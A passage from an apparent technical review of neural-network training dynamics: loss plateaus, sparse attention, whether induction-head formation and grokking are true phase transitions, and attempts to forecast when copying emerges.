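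This is zero for a linear function and very small near the origin for a smooth one. For the S-shaped function tanh, it is about $-\tfrac23 z^3$, or −0.0007 at $z = 0.1$. So while the signals inside the network are small, the layers stay nearly balanced, and a single number is enough to describe how the network leaves the saddle.

The quantity $\Gamma$ is the length of the vector $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, the average of the input multiplied by the target, so it can be computed from the training data before training begins. Contributions from separate parts of the target add as vectors, so they can cancel. Two features that contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1) give $\Gamma = 1.41$. If the second contributes (−0.8, 0.6) instead, it is equally strong alone, but $\Gamma$ falls to 0.63 and the escape takes about 2.2 times as long. When Rawal and DeWeese tested several measures of the signal, predictions based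 on $\Gamma$ were off by 0.8% on average, while predictions based on measures that ignored the angles between features were off by 38% to 49%.

They also tested the law on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The predicted escape times closely matched the observed ones, including when they trained with ordinary gradient descent or small random batches instead of gradient flow. The theory doesn't supply the law's constant multiplier, so they measured one escape for each number of small layers and predicted the others from it. The comparison therefore tests how the escape time changes, not its absolute value. In a separate test with four small layers, the constant stayed within about 1% as long as the starting scale was at most 27% of the threshold that defined escape, but it had drifted by almost 10% at 60% of the threshold.

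The law applies to fully connected networks with a single output, trained on squared error. The activation must be smooth, pass through the origin and have a positive slope there, which excludes ReLU. $\Gamma$ must be positive, which rules out parity tasks with two or more relevant bits, where no single bit correlates with the answer.

The theory also covers only the first escape and predicts no stages within it. Because the output is one number, the correlations form a single vector, and the network moves along one direction even if the target contains many features. This is consistent with the staircase in Saxe and colleagues' networks, which had many outputs and so could have several modes of different strengths. Rawal and DeWeese leave open what happens after the first escape, including whether their networks learn the remaining features in stages.

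For transformers, the law mostly shows that a long plateau doesn't follow from depth alone. In a transformer, unlike in the networks that Rawal and DeWeese analysed, the signal can pass through a layer with small weights almost unchanged, because the layer only adds to it. Models with 4 and 40 layers learn to copy in roughly the same window of training, which fits this conclusion but doesn't test the law. Whether a network has enough layers to represent copying at all is a separate question.

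### Attention and weights

Attention can create a plateau even if no layer starts with especially small weights. At the beginning of training, an attention head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, so in a passage of 512 tokens, the one relevant token gets about 0.2% of it. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how long it takes to go from this even spread to sparse attention, where a few tokens get nearly all the attention.

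In their task, each input contains $T$ random vectors of $d$ numbers, and the right answer is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix $W^*$. The network has to learn both which position matters and which matrix to apply. Its simplified attention layer learns one score for each position, regardless of what the position contains. It uses these scores to take a weighted average of the vectors, then multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W$.

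Under a few assumptions, two numbers describe the whole network. One is $w$, which measures how far $W$ has grown towards $W^*$ and equals $\sqrt d$ when the network has learned the task. The other is $\Delta a$, the lead of the last position's attention score over the rest. It determines the share of attention on the last position:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a}}$$

Both numbers start at zero and then follow

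$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\left(\alpha e - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 w}{T-1}\right)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,w}{d}\left(e + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,w}{T-1}\right)$$

Here $e = \sqrt d-\alpha w$ is how far the network still is from the right answer. In each bracket, the term with $e$ comes from the relevant vector, and the other term comes from the remaining vectors.

At the start $w = 0$, so the right-hand side of the second equation is zero. Shifting attention to any position does not reduce the loss while the network can't use the vector there. The matrix receives only a weak signal, because the relevant vector makes up $1/T$ of the average, so $w$ grows at a rate of $1/(T\sqrt d)$. At that rate, with $T = 512$ and $d = 64$, $w$ would take about 33,000 time units to reach its final value of 8. But as $w$ grows, attention begins to shift towards the last position. This strengthens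 the signal for $w$, which in turn speeds up the shift in attention, and the loss drops sharply.

Linearising the equations around the start gives

$$w \approx \sinh(\lambda t), \qquad \Delta a \approx \cosh(\lambda t)-1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{T\sqrt d}$$

and the time until the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is approximately

$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon T\sqrt d\right)$$

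Apart from the logarithm, the length of the plateau is therefore proportional to $T\sqrt d$, so it doubles if the input length $T$ doubles or the vector dimension $d$ quadruples. In simulations of the simplified network, a power law with almost exactly these exponents fitted the plateau lengths very well.

One might expect two quantities that help each other grow to produce only a logarithmic delay, as in the product of two weights. The exponential in attention changes this. The score's rate of growth contains a factor of $\alpha$, and so does the effect of the score on the share of attention. Early in training, these combine to give

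$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \frac{\alpha^2 w}{\sqrt d}$$

$\alpha$ therefore grows at a rate proportional to its square, as in the product of three weights, where the delay was about one divided by the starting value. Since $\alpha$ starts at $1/T$, the length of the plateau is proportional to $T$.

The matrix has to start learning before attention does. Similarly, in Reddy's reduced model of copying, the classifier has to begin recognising labels before changes to attention can reduce the loss. The two models describe different tasks, but in both, one part can improve by itself, and its improvement gives the other part a gradient to learn from.

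### How repetition shortens the plateau

The formula suggests that the plateau should be shorter when the relevant vector is easier to find. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with two kinds of repetition. In the first, the relevant vector appears $B$ times in the same input. Even uniform attention then gives the copies $B/T$ of the total weight, and the plateau's length becomes proportional to $T\sqrt d/B$, so four copies should cut it to roughly a quarter. Simulations of the simplified network matched this prediction almost exactly.

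In the second kind, one particular vector turns up in the relevant position more often than others across the training set. With probability $p$, the last vector is this special one, and otherwise it is random. The predicted plateau is proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2 d+(1-p)^2}}$$

For $d = 64$, repeating the vector in 10% of the inputs shortens the plateau by about 17%, and repeating it in half of them shortens the plateau to about a quarter of its original length. The network quickly learns what to do with the repeated vector, and attention then moves to the right position, which helps the network learn the answers for the other vectors too. The plateau becomes shorter even on test inputs without repetition. Later in training, however, the network learns more slowly than it would have from varied data, because it sees fewer examples of the other vectors.

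Next, the researchers trained real transformers with two layers and four heads per layer on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant vector could be at any position and an extra input marked it. The loss still plateaued and then dropped sharply, and repetition still made the drop come earlier. But the plateau grew as $d^{1.29}(T/B)^{0.80}$, so it depended much more on the dimension $d$ and less on the sequence length $T$ than in the theory. The details of the task account for part of this difference. In a smaller set of experiments, fixing the relevant position lowered the exponent for $T$ from 0.58 to about 0.3.

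Depth had very little effect on how long the plateau lasted. When Zucchet and colleagues varied the size of the transformer, the length of the plateau grew as the number of layers to the power 0.06 and the number of heads to the power 0.16. Doubling the layers therefore lengthened it by about 4%, and doubling the heads by about 12%. They didn't adjust the learning rate for each size, so even these small effects may be partly due to the learning rate.

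Their last experiment uses associative recall, a task closer to copying. The network reads a list of pairs followed by a query, and must give the query's partner. If the pairs are Y–I, A–X, U–R, Z–Y and C–A and the query is Z, the answer is Y. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head. In a four-layer network, the third layer learned to join each token with the one before it, and the fourth learned to find the match for the query. Both attention patterns developed together in a single transition.

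The number of steps before accuracy reached 5% grew roughly as

$$N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs in the list. Doubling the vocabulary made learning take about 1.7 times as long, but doubling the list made it take almost five times as long. The simple theory has an exponent of about 1 for length, so it doesn't explain the second figure. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is so high because two sparse attention patterns have to form together, and each adds to it. This would fit Singh and colleagues' finding that the plateau is longest when several subcircuits are missing, but nobody has derived the exponent or tested the explanation directly.

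Repeating the query within the list made the transition happen up to four times earlier, and using some queries more often across the training set made it happen up to twice as early. Too much repetition hurt test performance. If the query appears several times, the network can often succeed by choosing the most frequent value in the list, but this strategy fails on test lists without repetition. In some runs with heavy repetition, test accuracy began to rise only late in training, much as in grokking.

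This may be another reason Reddy's networks learned to copy more readily when the same class appeared several times in one context. Attention starts out uniform, and repetition reduces how much it has to change.

### Where the models stop applying

Most of these results depend on starting close to a saddle. In the product of three weights, starting at 0.5 instead of 0.01 moves the half-way point from 99 time units to about 1, so there is no plateau. Developers usually choose starting weights that let signals pass through every layer at about their original strength, so the theories based on small weights may not describe the first part of a normal run. Zucchet and colleagues' model also starts with $W$ at zero, but its long delay comes mainly from uniform attention, which is common at the start of training whatever the size of the other weights. This makes it the most relevant of these models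 to copying, even though it contains only one attention pattern and copying needs two.

The tasks are also much simpler than predicting text. Each has one fixed target, and the theorist knows in advance which correlations or positions matter. In a language model, the copying transition comes after the network has already learned word frequencies and common word pairs. Predicting its timing from these equations would require knowing which saddle the network is near at that point and how strong the gradient towards copying is, and nobody has measured either in a full-scale model.

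Gradient flow is another simplification, and probably the most serious one for transformers. Most developers train transformers with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight with a tiny gradient can then move as fast as one with a large gradient. In the extreme case, an optimiser that used only the sign of the gradient would move every weight in the product example at the same constant speed. Weights starting at 0.01 and 0.001 would then take almost the same time to reach 0.794, whereas under gradient flow they take 99 and 999 time units.

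Adam doesn't go that far in practice, because random variation between batches also enlarges the recent gradients, which reduces the step. Zucchet and colleagues still saw plateaus with Adam, but they were much shorter. In a transformer with one layer and one head, the plateau grew as $d^{1.44}T^{1.07}$ with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and as $d^{1.31}T^{0.57}$ with Adam. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam was almost 100 times faster. The exponent for length with stochastic gradient descent is close to the theoretical value of 1, but the exponent for dimension is far above one half with either optimiser.

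The models predict more reliably which changes lengthen or shorten a plateau than how long it will last. In every set-up that Zucchet and colleagues tried, longer inputs lengthened the plateau and repetition shortened it, but the exponents changed with the task, the architecture and the optimiser.

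## Whether these are phase transitions in the physicist's sense

Training a product of only three weights can produce a long plateau followed by a steep drop in the loss. A sudden drop is therefore not enough to show a phase transition, which in physics is a property of very large systems. Some results on copying and grokking come close to the physical definition, but the transitions mostly occur as something other than training time varies.

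### First-order, second-order and crossover

A phase is a stable state of a large system, such as liquid water or steam. Changing a control parameter, such as temperature, can move the system from one phase to another. An order parameter is a number that shows which phase the system is in.

Boiling is a first-order transition. At normal pressure, the density of water drops by a factor of about 1,600 at 100 °C, and liquid and steam coexist while the water boils. A heated iron magnet goes through a second-order transition. Its magnetisation shrinks continuously and reaches zero at about 770 °C. Honey gets runnier as it warms, but there is no particular temperature at which it changes from thick to runny, so this is only a crossover.

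Physicists picture the difference with a curve that gives the system's energy for each value of the order parameter. The system settles at the lowest point. In a first-order transition, the curve has two dips with a hump between them, and the lowest point jumps from one dip to the other when the second becomes deeper. In a second-order transition, a single dip at zero flattens out, and the lowest point then moves away from zero without a jump. In a crossover, the lowest point moves smoothly throughout.

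A formula from the primer in Lavie and colleagues' paper shows how smooth changes can produce a jump. With convenient numbers, the energy is

$$s(m) = \frac{r}{2}m^2 - m^4 + \frac{1}{2}m^6$$

where $m$ is the order parameter and $r$ the control parameter. At $r = 1$ this equals $\tfrac12 m^2(1-m^2)^2$, which has equally deep dips at 0 and ±1. If $r$ is slightly larger, the lowest point is at 0, and if it is slightly smaller, the lowest points are near ±1. With $\tfrac{r}{2}m^2+\tfrac14 m^4$ instead, the transition is second-order. The lowest point stays at 0 until $r$ turns negative, then moves to 0.1 at $r = -0.01$ and 0.2 at $r = -0.04$.

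Strictly speaking, the jump exists only in an infinitely large system. The probability of a state is proportional to $e^{-\Lambda s(m)}$, where $\Lambda$ grows with the size of the system. If two dips differ in height by 0.01, the deeper one is only 2.7 times as likely when $\Lambda = 100$, but about 22,000 times as likely when $\Lambda = 1{,}000$. The change therefore becomes sharper as the system grows.

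Good evidence for a phase transition is an order parameter, measured in systems of several sizes, that changes more sharply in larger systems. For a first-order transition, both states should also appear near the boundary. A steep curve from one network shows neither. The theory also describes systems in equilibrium, whereas a network in training is still changing. The natural control parameter for a network is therefore something like the amount of data, and the natural time to measure the network is at the end of training.

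### The first half of the copying circuit

Lavie and colleagues' theory explains the jump in their one-layer copying task, which stands in for the previous-token head. The theory is Bayesian, so it assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights rather than following a training run. This probability is higher if the weights are small and fit the training examples well. The probability of an attention pattern is the sum of the probabilities of all settings that produce it, and the negative logarithm of that sum serves as the energy curve.

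For sequences of $L$ tokens, they write the table of attention weights as a mixture of two patterns:

$$G = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt{L}}$$

The first pattern, in which every entry is $1/L$, spreads attention evenly over the sequence. The second, $G^*$, puts all attention on the preceding token. Their strengths, $c_1$ and $c_G$, are the order parameters.

With ordinary softmax attention, the weights at each position add up to 1, so $c_1 = 1 - c_G/\sqrt{L}$ and only one of the two numbers is needed. For 25 tokens, $c_G$ is 0 for even attention and 5 for perfect copying. The energy curve has one dip near even attention and another at strong copying. At about 300 training examples, the second dip becomes deeper than the first and the attention pattern jumps, which is a first-order transition. The theory also predicts where the jump occurs for other sequence lengths and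 vocabularies, and its predictions closely matched the results from trained networks. The required number of examples grows roughly as $L\ln^2 L$, so 100 tokens require about eight times as many as 25.

Linear attention has no such constraint, so both strengths can be zero. As the data increase, attention spread evenly over the sequence appears first, growing continuously from zero in a second-order transition. The theory places this transition at about 23 examples, but Lavie and colleagues put it at about 100 in their experiments, so the match is looser than for softmax. With several hundred examples, attention gradually shifts from the whole sequence to the preceding token. This later change is only a crossover, because the first transition already broke the symmetry between positive and negative values, which had been equally good, and no symmetry remains to be broken.

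The result describes what changes with the amount of training data, not with training time, so it doesn't show that a single network will jump from spreading attention evenly to copying at a particular training step. With linear attention, the stages resemble the shift from counting single tokens to counting pairs in Edelman and colleagues' training runs, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the result explains that shift.

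The theory also leaves out the second half of the circuit, the induction head. The experiments used random tokens and gave the networks the right answer for every position, whereas a language model has to learn that marking the preceding token is useful. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer network as the natural next step, partly because adding an induction head might change the kind of transition.

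### Fit against complexity

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, applies the Bayesian view to a much wider class of models. After $n$ training examples, the theory assigns each region of weight space a free energy, approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

and the region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. $L$ is the loss at the best point in the region. The number $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex that solution is. As $n$ grows from 100 to 1,000, the first term becomes ten times as large and the second only 1.5 times, if the loss stays the same. With few examples a simple solution can therefore win despite its higher loss, and with more examples a complex one takes over.

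Complexity here means how precisely the weights must be set. The volume of weight settings that keep the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ decreases. For one weight with a loss of $w^2$, the allowed range is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, $\lambda = 1/4$. If $\varepsilon$ becomes 10,000 times smaller, the range shrinks by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$.

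Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared this kind of transition with what happens during training. Their network compresses six features into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and many of the important solutions arrange the arrows as the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five features and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six:

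| Solution | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

With smaller terms included, the formula predicts that the hexagon will overtake the pentagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled networks in proportion to their Bayesian probability, the switch came between 600 and 700. This is a good test because they had derived both coefficients mathematically beforehand. But the network has only 18 weights, so the switch is spread over a range of sample sizes, as expected in a small system.

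Ordinary training also paused at solutions of the predicted kinds, and the estimated complexity rose when the loss dropped. However, the switch from pentagon to hexagon, which Chen, Lau and colleagues had clearly confirmed in the Bayesian case, never appeared in a training run. The loss barrier between two solutions may be too high for gradient descent to cross, even if the second solution is much more probable. They therefore propose only that transitions seen in training have an underlying Bayesian transition. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. They also started many runs close to a poor solution to make transitions easier to observe, so the runs don't show how common such transitions are from ordinary starting weights.

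### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the local learning coefficient to a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. At each checkpoint, they let the weights wander randomly nearby and measured how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means a low coefficient. They then divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing:

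| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |

They found no significant change in a fifth stage. They set the stage boundaries using only the coefficient, without any knowledge of induction heads, which makes the match with the copying circuit more convincing. The heads that later became previous-token and induction heads also began to share internal directions during the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's output.

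A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input, also in five stages. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them, and later became worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. Both models went through similar stages when trained with other seeds.

Hoogland and colleagues' evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, so "drives" in their title is too strong. Some stages contradict the simple idea that complexity rises as loss falls. The coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and again in the later stages of the second model. Existing theories don't explain these falls. Under the free energy formula, a simpler solution can be preferred to a more complex one with equal loss, but the formula doesn't predict when this should happen.

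More importantly, the boundaries between these stages are not phase boundaries in the physicist's sense. Some of the stages last for thousands of steps, and Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models. They say that later work by Wang and others (2025) measures the coefficient separately for parts of a network and for different kinds of data. This describes development in finer detail but does not test whether a transition sharpens with size.

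### Grokking as boiling

The argument that grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense starts from an idea similar to one in Lavie and colleagues' theory of copying. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) studied networks that had trained with noise until they settled. In one task, the target was a linear function of the input plus a cubic correction, both along the same direction. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction.

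Before the transition, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At the transition, some neurons jump to an overlap of about 1 or −1 while the rest stay near zero. The neurons that jump reduce the prediction error, so there is less of it to drive the others. Similarly, the first droplets in compressed vapour lower the pressure, which stops the remaining vapour from condensing at once. The remaining neurons jump only when there is more data or less noise.

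Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes and varied the noise. As the networks and data sets grew together, the change became sharper and the distribution of overlaps matched the theory more closely. These results meet all three requirements. The change also lets the network learn from less data. It began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas a network with fixed features would need about 500,000.

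It is less clear how much this explains about grokking. The control parameters are noise, data and width, not time. The main approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking, although Rubin and colleagues report the same change in features in finite data sets where the gap is visible. In their theory of modular addition, the data set contains every possible pair, leaving no unseen pairs to generalise to. They make a strong case that neurons learn features through a first-order transition, but a weaker case that this explains the long delay in grokking.

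In earlier work on simpler models, *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) derived exact results for the probability of grokking, the distribution of grokking times and the critical exponents. A critical exponent is the power with which a quantity changes near a transition, such as the ½ in $\sqrt{-r}$ for the second-order curve above. Unlike most of this work, their theory describes gradient descent over time, but Rubin and colleagues object that it is hard to define representation learning in models this simple.

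### The finite-size test

Bi and colleagues borrowed a standard procedure from physics to test grokking on modular addition. Their control parameter is the fraction of all input pairs that are in the training set. They use the modulus $p$ as the system size and keep the transformer the same throughout. Their order parameter $m$ compares how much the network's internal vectors vary along their five main directions with how much they vary along the rest. It is large when a few directions dominate, as in a network that has learned addition as rotation.

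For every size and training fraction, they trained 50 seeds and calculated

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

where the brackets stand for averages over seeds. If all seeds agree, $U$ is 2/3, and it falls as they spread out. In a crossover, the curves of $U$ for different sizes need not meet. At a true transition they should cross at the same training fraction, because the fluctuations there look alike at every size.

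The curves did cross at nearly the same point, a fraction of about 0.39 for 13 primes. In a denser experiment with six primes up to 397, the crossing was at about 0.42, with a spread of only 0.019 between pairs of curves. The largest variation between seeds also kept growing with $p$. A power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 in AIC, a standard score for comparing fits. By the usual conversion, the power law is over 4,000 times as plausible.

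That number is less decisive than it sounds. The comparison uses only six sizes and a single formula for the alternative, and the estimated crossing point differed between the two experiments by more than it varied within the second. Because the transformer's size is fixed, experiments with much larger moduli might also test its capacity instead of the transition. Still, the test succeeded at several steps where it could have failed.

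The order of the transition is still unresolved. In the denser experiment, $U$ became negative at the two largest sizes, which is typical of a first-order transition. But the values of $m$ across seeds formed one group, not two, so there was no sign of coexisting states.

### Slow relaxation and other readings

A rival account compares grokking to glass. A liquid that cools too fast to crystallise becomes a glass, which then moves slowly towards equilibrium. As *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes it, Zhang and others (2025) proposed that quick memorisation leaves a network in a similar state. They found that generalising solutions fill a much larger part of weight space than memorising ones, and that the number of accessible states doesn't drop sharply between the two. The network could reach a generalising solution at any time, but is slow to do so.

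The glass account conflicts with Rubin and colleagues' first-order account less than it seems to. It concerns how long a network takes to settle, while the first-order account and Bi and colleagues' test concern which state the network ends up in with a given amount of data. A system can have a sharp boundary between its final states and still approach them slowly.

Metastable states are one way to connect the two. Very pure water in a smooth cup can stay liquid above 100 °C until a disturbance makes it boil. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a network likewise stays in a shallower dip until random noise in training carries it over the hump. In its linear network, training and test error stay on a plateau and then fall together. That fits the idea of escape, but in ordinary grokking the training error is already low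 before the test error falls, so the paper may explain a different delay. The paper itself suggests that "grokking" covers several distinct phenomena.

The claim with the least support comes from two preprints by a single author. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) treats large gradients like stress in an earthquake model, where an overloaded point passes some of its load to its neighbours. Wang measures the exponent $D$ by fitting the size of the largest resulting avalanche to $N^D$, where $N$ is the number of weights. On XOR, a task with four possible inputs, $D$ rose from 0.90 to 1.20 when the network learned the task. The network was trained and tested on the same four inputs, so this isn't grokking in the usual sense.

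In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), Wang tested modular addition with unseen pairs, and $D$ fell from 1.12 to 0.92. In runs that didn't grok, $D$ stayed above 1, which makes them a useful control. Wang interprets the opposite directions of change as approaches to a shared critical state at $D = 1$. A simpler reading is that avalanches change when a network learns, and how they change depends on the task. $D$ also changes continuously, and Wang can't check whether the change sharpens with network size, because he can calculate $D$ only by comparing networks of different sizes.

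### Which cases meet the definition

| Case | What varies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the preceding token, softmax attention | Amount of data | First-order, in theory and experiment |
| The same task, linear attention | Amount of data | Second-order, then a crossover |
| Features in Rubin and colleagues' two-layer networks | Noise, data or width | First-order, with a mixed phase |
| Modular addition in a transformer | Fraction of pairs in training | Probably a transition, order unknown |
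| Pentagon to hexagon | Amount of data | A Bayesian transition in one small system |
| Stages in small transformers | Training time | Shares only the name |
| Copying in language models | Training time | Shares only the name, so far |

Hong and Hong's shift from fragments to words belongs with the last two rows. They treat the coherence of words as an order parameter, but they studied only one model, so they can't show that the shift sharpens as models grow. Olsson and colleagues can't show this for the bump in language models' loss curves either, because their full-scale checkpoints are too sparse to measure how the bump's width depends on model size.

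A bump that became sharper in larger models still wouldn't settle whether the change is a phase transition, because an escape from a saddle point looks steeper on a graph of the whole run when training starts closer to that point, even if the network stays the same size.

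## Tests of whether a transition can be forecast

Explaining a finished training run is easier than forecasting a new one, because researchers can choose what to measure after seeing the result. For an ability they already know about, they may try to predict whether it will appear under certain training settings, at roughly which step, or how one run will differ from another with the same settings. Predicting an ability that nobody has thought to test for is much harder.

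### Timing from batch size and context size

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts, before training starts, how many steps a language model will take to begin forming induction heads. With $B$ for the number of passages per step and $C$ for the number of tokens per passage, they found

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

They fitted this formula to 29 models they had trained themselves, with 50 to 350 million weights, and to six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. For a batch of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, it gives 573,800/(2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 steps, which is 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, because each step uses twice as many.

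Adding model size to the formula didn't help. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.125. A model ten times as large could therefore need anywhere from about a quarter fewer steps to a third more, so the result rules out only effects larger than that.

The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens is 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy, because the researchers calculated it on the same models they used for the fit, and because counting in tokens multiplies both the prediction and the observation by the same $B \times C$. When they left out a fifth of the models at a time and predicted the number of steps for those, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still good for a formula with three constants.

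The six set-ups that Aoyama and colleagues trained with three seeds each show where the formula goes wrong (one of the three runs in each row was also part of the fit):

| Passages per step | Tokens per passage | Steps by the formula | Steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
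| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

By the formula, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens per passage should have cut the number of steps by 35%, but it cut them by only 11%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the benefit of seeing more text per step levels off, while finding the right token among more candidates keeps getting harder. The second effect would fit Zucchet and colleagues' result that longer inputs lengthen the plateau. If Aoyama and colleagues are right, the formula will be least reliable for the long passages that developers of large models use.

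### Pythia and OLMo against the formula

Pythia trained on 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each per step, so the formula predicts the change after about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. The observed change came later. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested checkpoints from five Pythia runs with 70 to 410 million weights. The models showed no sign of copying at 1.07 billion tokens but copied well at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion.

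Part of the gap comes from how the two papers define the event. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight lines to the curve of the prefix-matching score and use the first bend, which marks the start of the rise. Howe dates the event to the point where the model's advantage on repeated random tokens reaches 2 nats, which is well into the rise. But this difference can't explain the whole gap, because at 1.07 billion tokens the best prefix-matching score was still only 0.019, so the rise had hardly begun. The formula's prediction is therefore at least a quarter of a billion tokens too early, even though Pythia models were among those used to fit it.

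The Pythia runs are also a weak test of whether model size affects when a model learns to copy. They have no checkpoints between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, so one model could have learned to copy after almost twice as many tokens as another, and the checkpoints would not show the difference.

OLMo is a harder case for the formula. Its models read about 4 million tokens per step, and for passages of between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens the formula would put the transition at roughly 1 to 1.5 billion tokens. Howe found that at 8 billion tokens an OLMo model's copying advantage was still only 0.71 nats, and that it passed 2 nats by 12 billion. The rise may have started somewhat before 8 billion, but the formula still seems to be several times too early. (This also means that the transition probably wasn't over by OLMo's first checkpoint, as Aoyama and colleagues had assumed.)

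The learning rate is one possible reason. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their models with the same peak learning rate, so their formula has no term for it. They also note that a different vocabulary size would probably shift the transition. For now, the formula is best treated as a rule for models trained much like theirs.

### How much repetition copying needs

Some training texts never produce induction heads, whatever the batch size. When Aoyama and colleagues trained on ordinary text cut into passages of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. More than 95% of those passages contained no repeated pair of tokens, so copying could hardly improve the model's predictions.

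To find the threshold, they trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of those four, only the second A and the second E are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

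The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that didn't is roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

Induction heads form only if reliability is at least about 0.20 when half of all tokens are repeats, 0.37 when a tenth are, and 0.89 when one in a hundred is. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not with the two values swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs.

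Repetition alone isn't enough either. When each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repetition, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Other measures showed some copying in those models, so the result depends partly on the metric.

This boundary is useful for forecasting whether copying will appear, but it comes from two-layer models trained for a billion tokens on 64-token passages. A model just below the boundary might learn to copy with longer training. The boundary also gives little information about when copying will appear. On ordinary text, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster once the rise had started, but had no significant effect on when it started.

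### Watching for the previous-token head

A formula based only on settings gives the same prediction for every random seed. Howe instead tried to forecast individual runs by watching for a precursor, the previous-token head. The work is an unreviewed, single-author preprint, and its forecasts of individual runs cover only two-layer transformers trained on artificial languages. But Howe scored forecasts unusually strictly, recording the rules and the conditions for failure in a public repository before each test and reporting the tests that failed.

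The main experiment used 30 runs that differed only in their seed. The language repeated passages at varying distances, so a network couldn't succeed by always looking back a fixed number of tokens. The alarm went off when the first layer's score for attending to the preceding token reached 0.10. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the training steps needed to reach copying. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, so runs with an earlier alarm almost always learned to copy earlier.

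A rule based on the training loss also had a rank correlation of 0.977 when Howe gave it the best possible threshold, chosen with hindsight. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the alarm came 25 steps too late, so the rule was detecting the cliff as it happened. Judging a forecast therefore requires the lead time as well as the correlation.

The models' first small improvements at copying were no use for timing. Their rank correlation with the event was −0.03.

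Copying appeared at similar times in all the runs, so even without the precursor, someone who had seen the other runs could guess 6,525 steps for every new seed and be wrong by at most 875. Howe used the first 15 seeds to set a window of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and copying appeared within that window in all 15 remaining seeds. The precursor thus reduces the uncertainty substantially, from 1,750 steps to 300.

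Howe then applied the same window to two new set-ups. The event fell within the window in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 out of 10 runs with a new artificial language. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each included only three runs in which copying was impossible.

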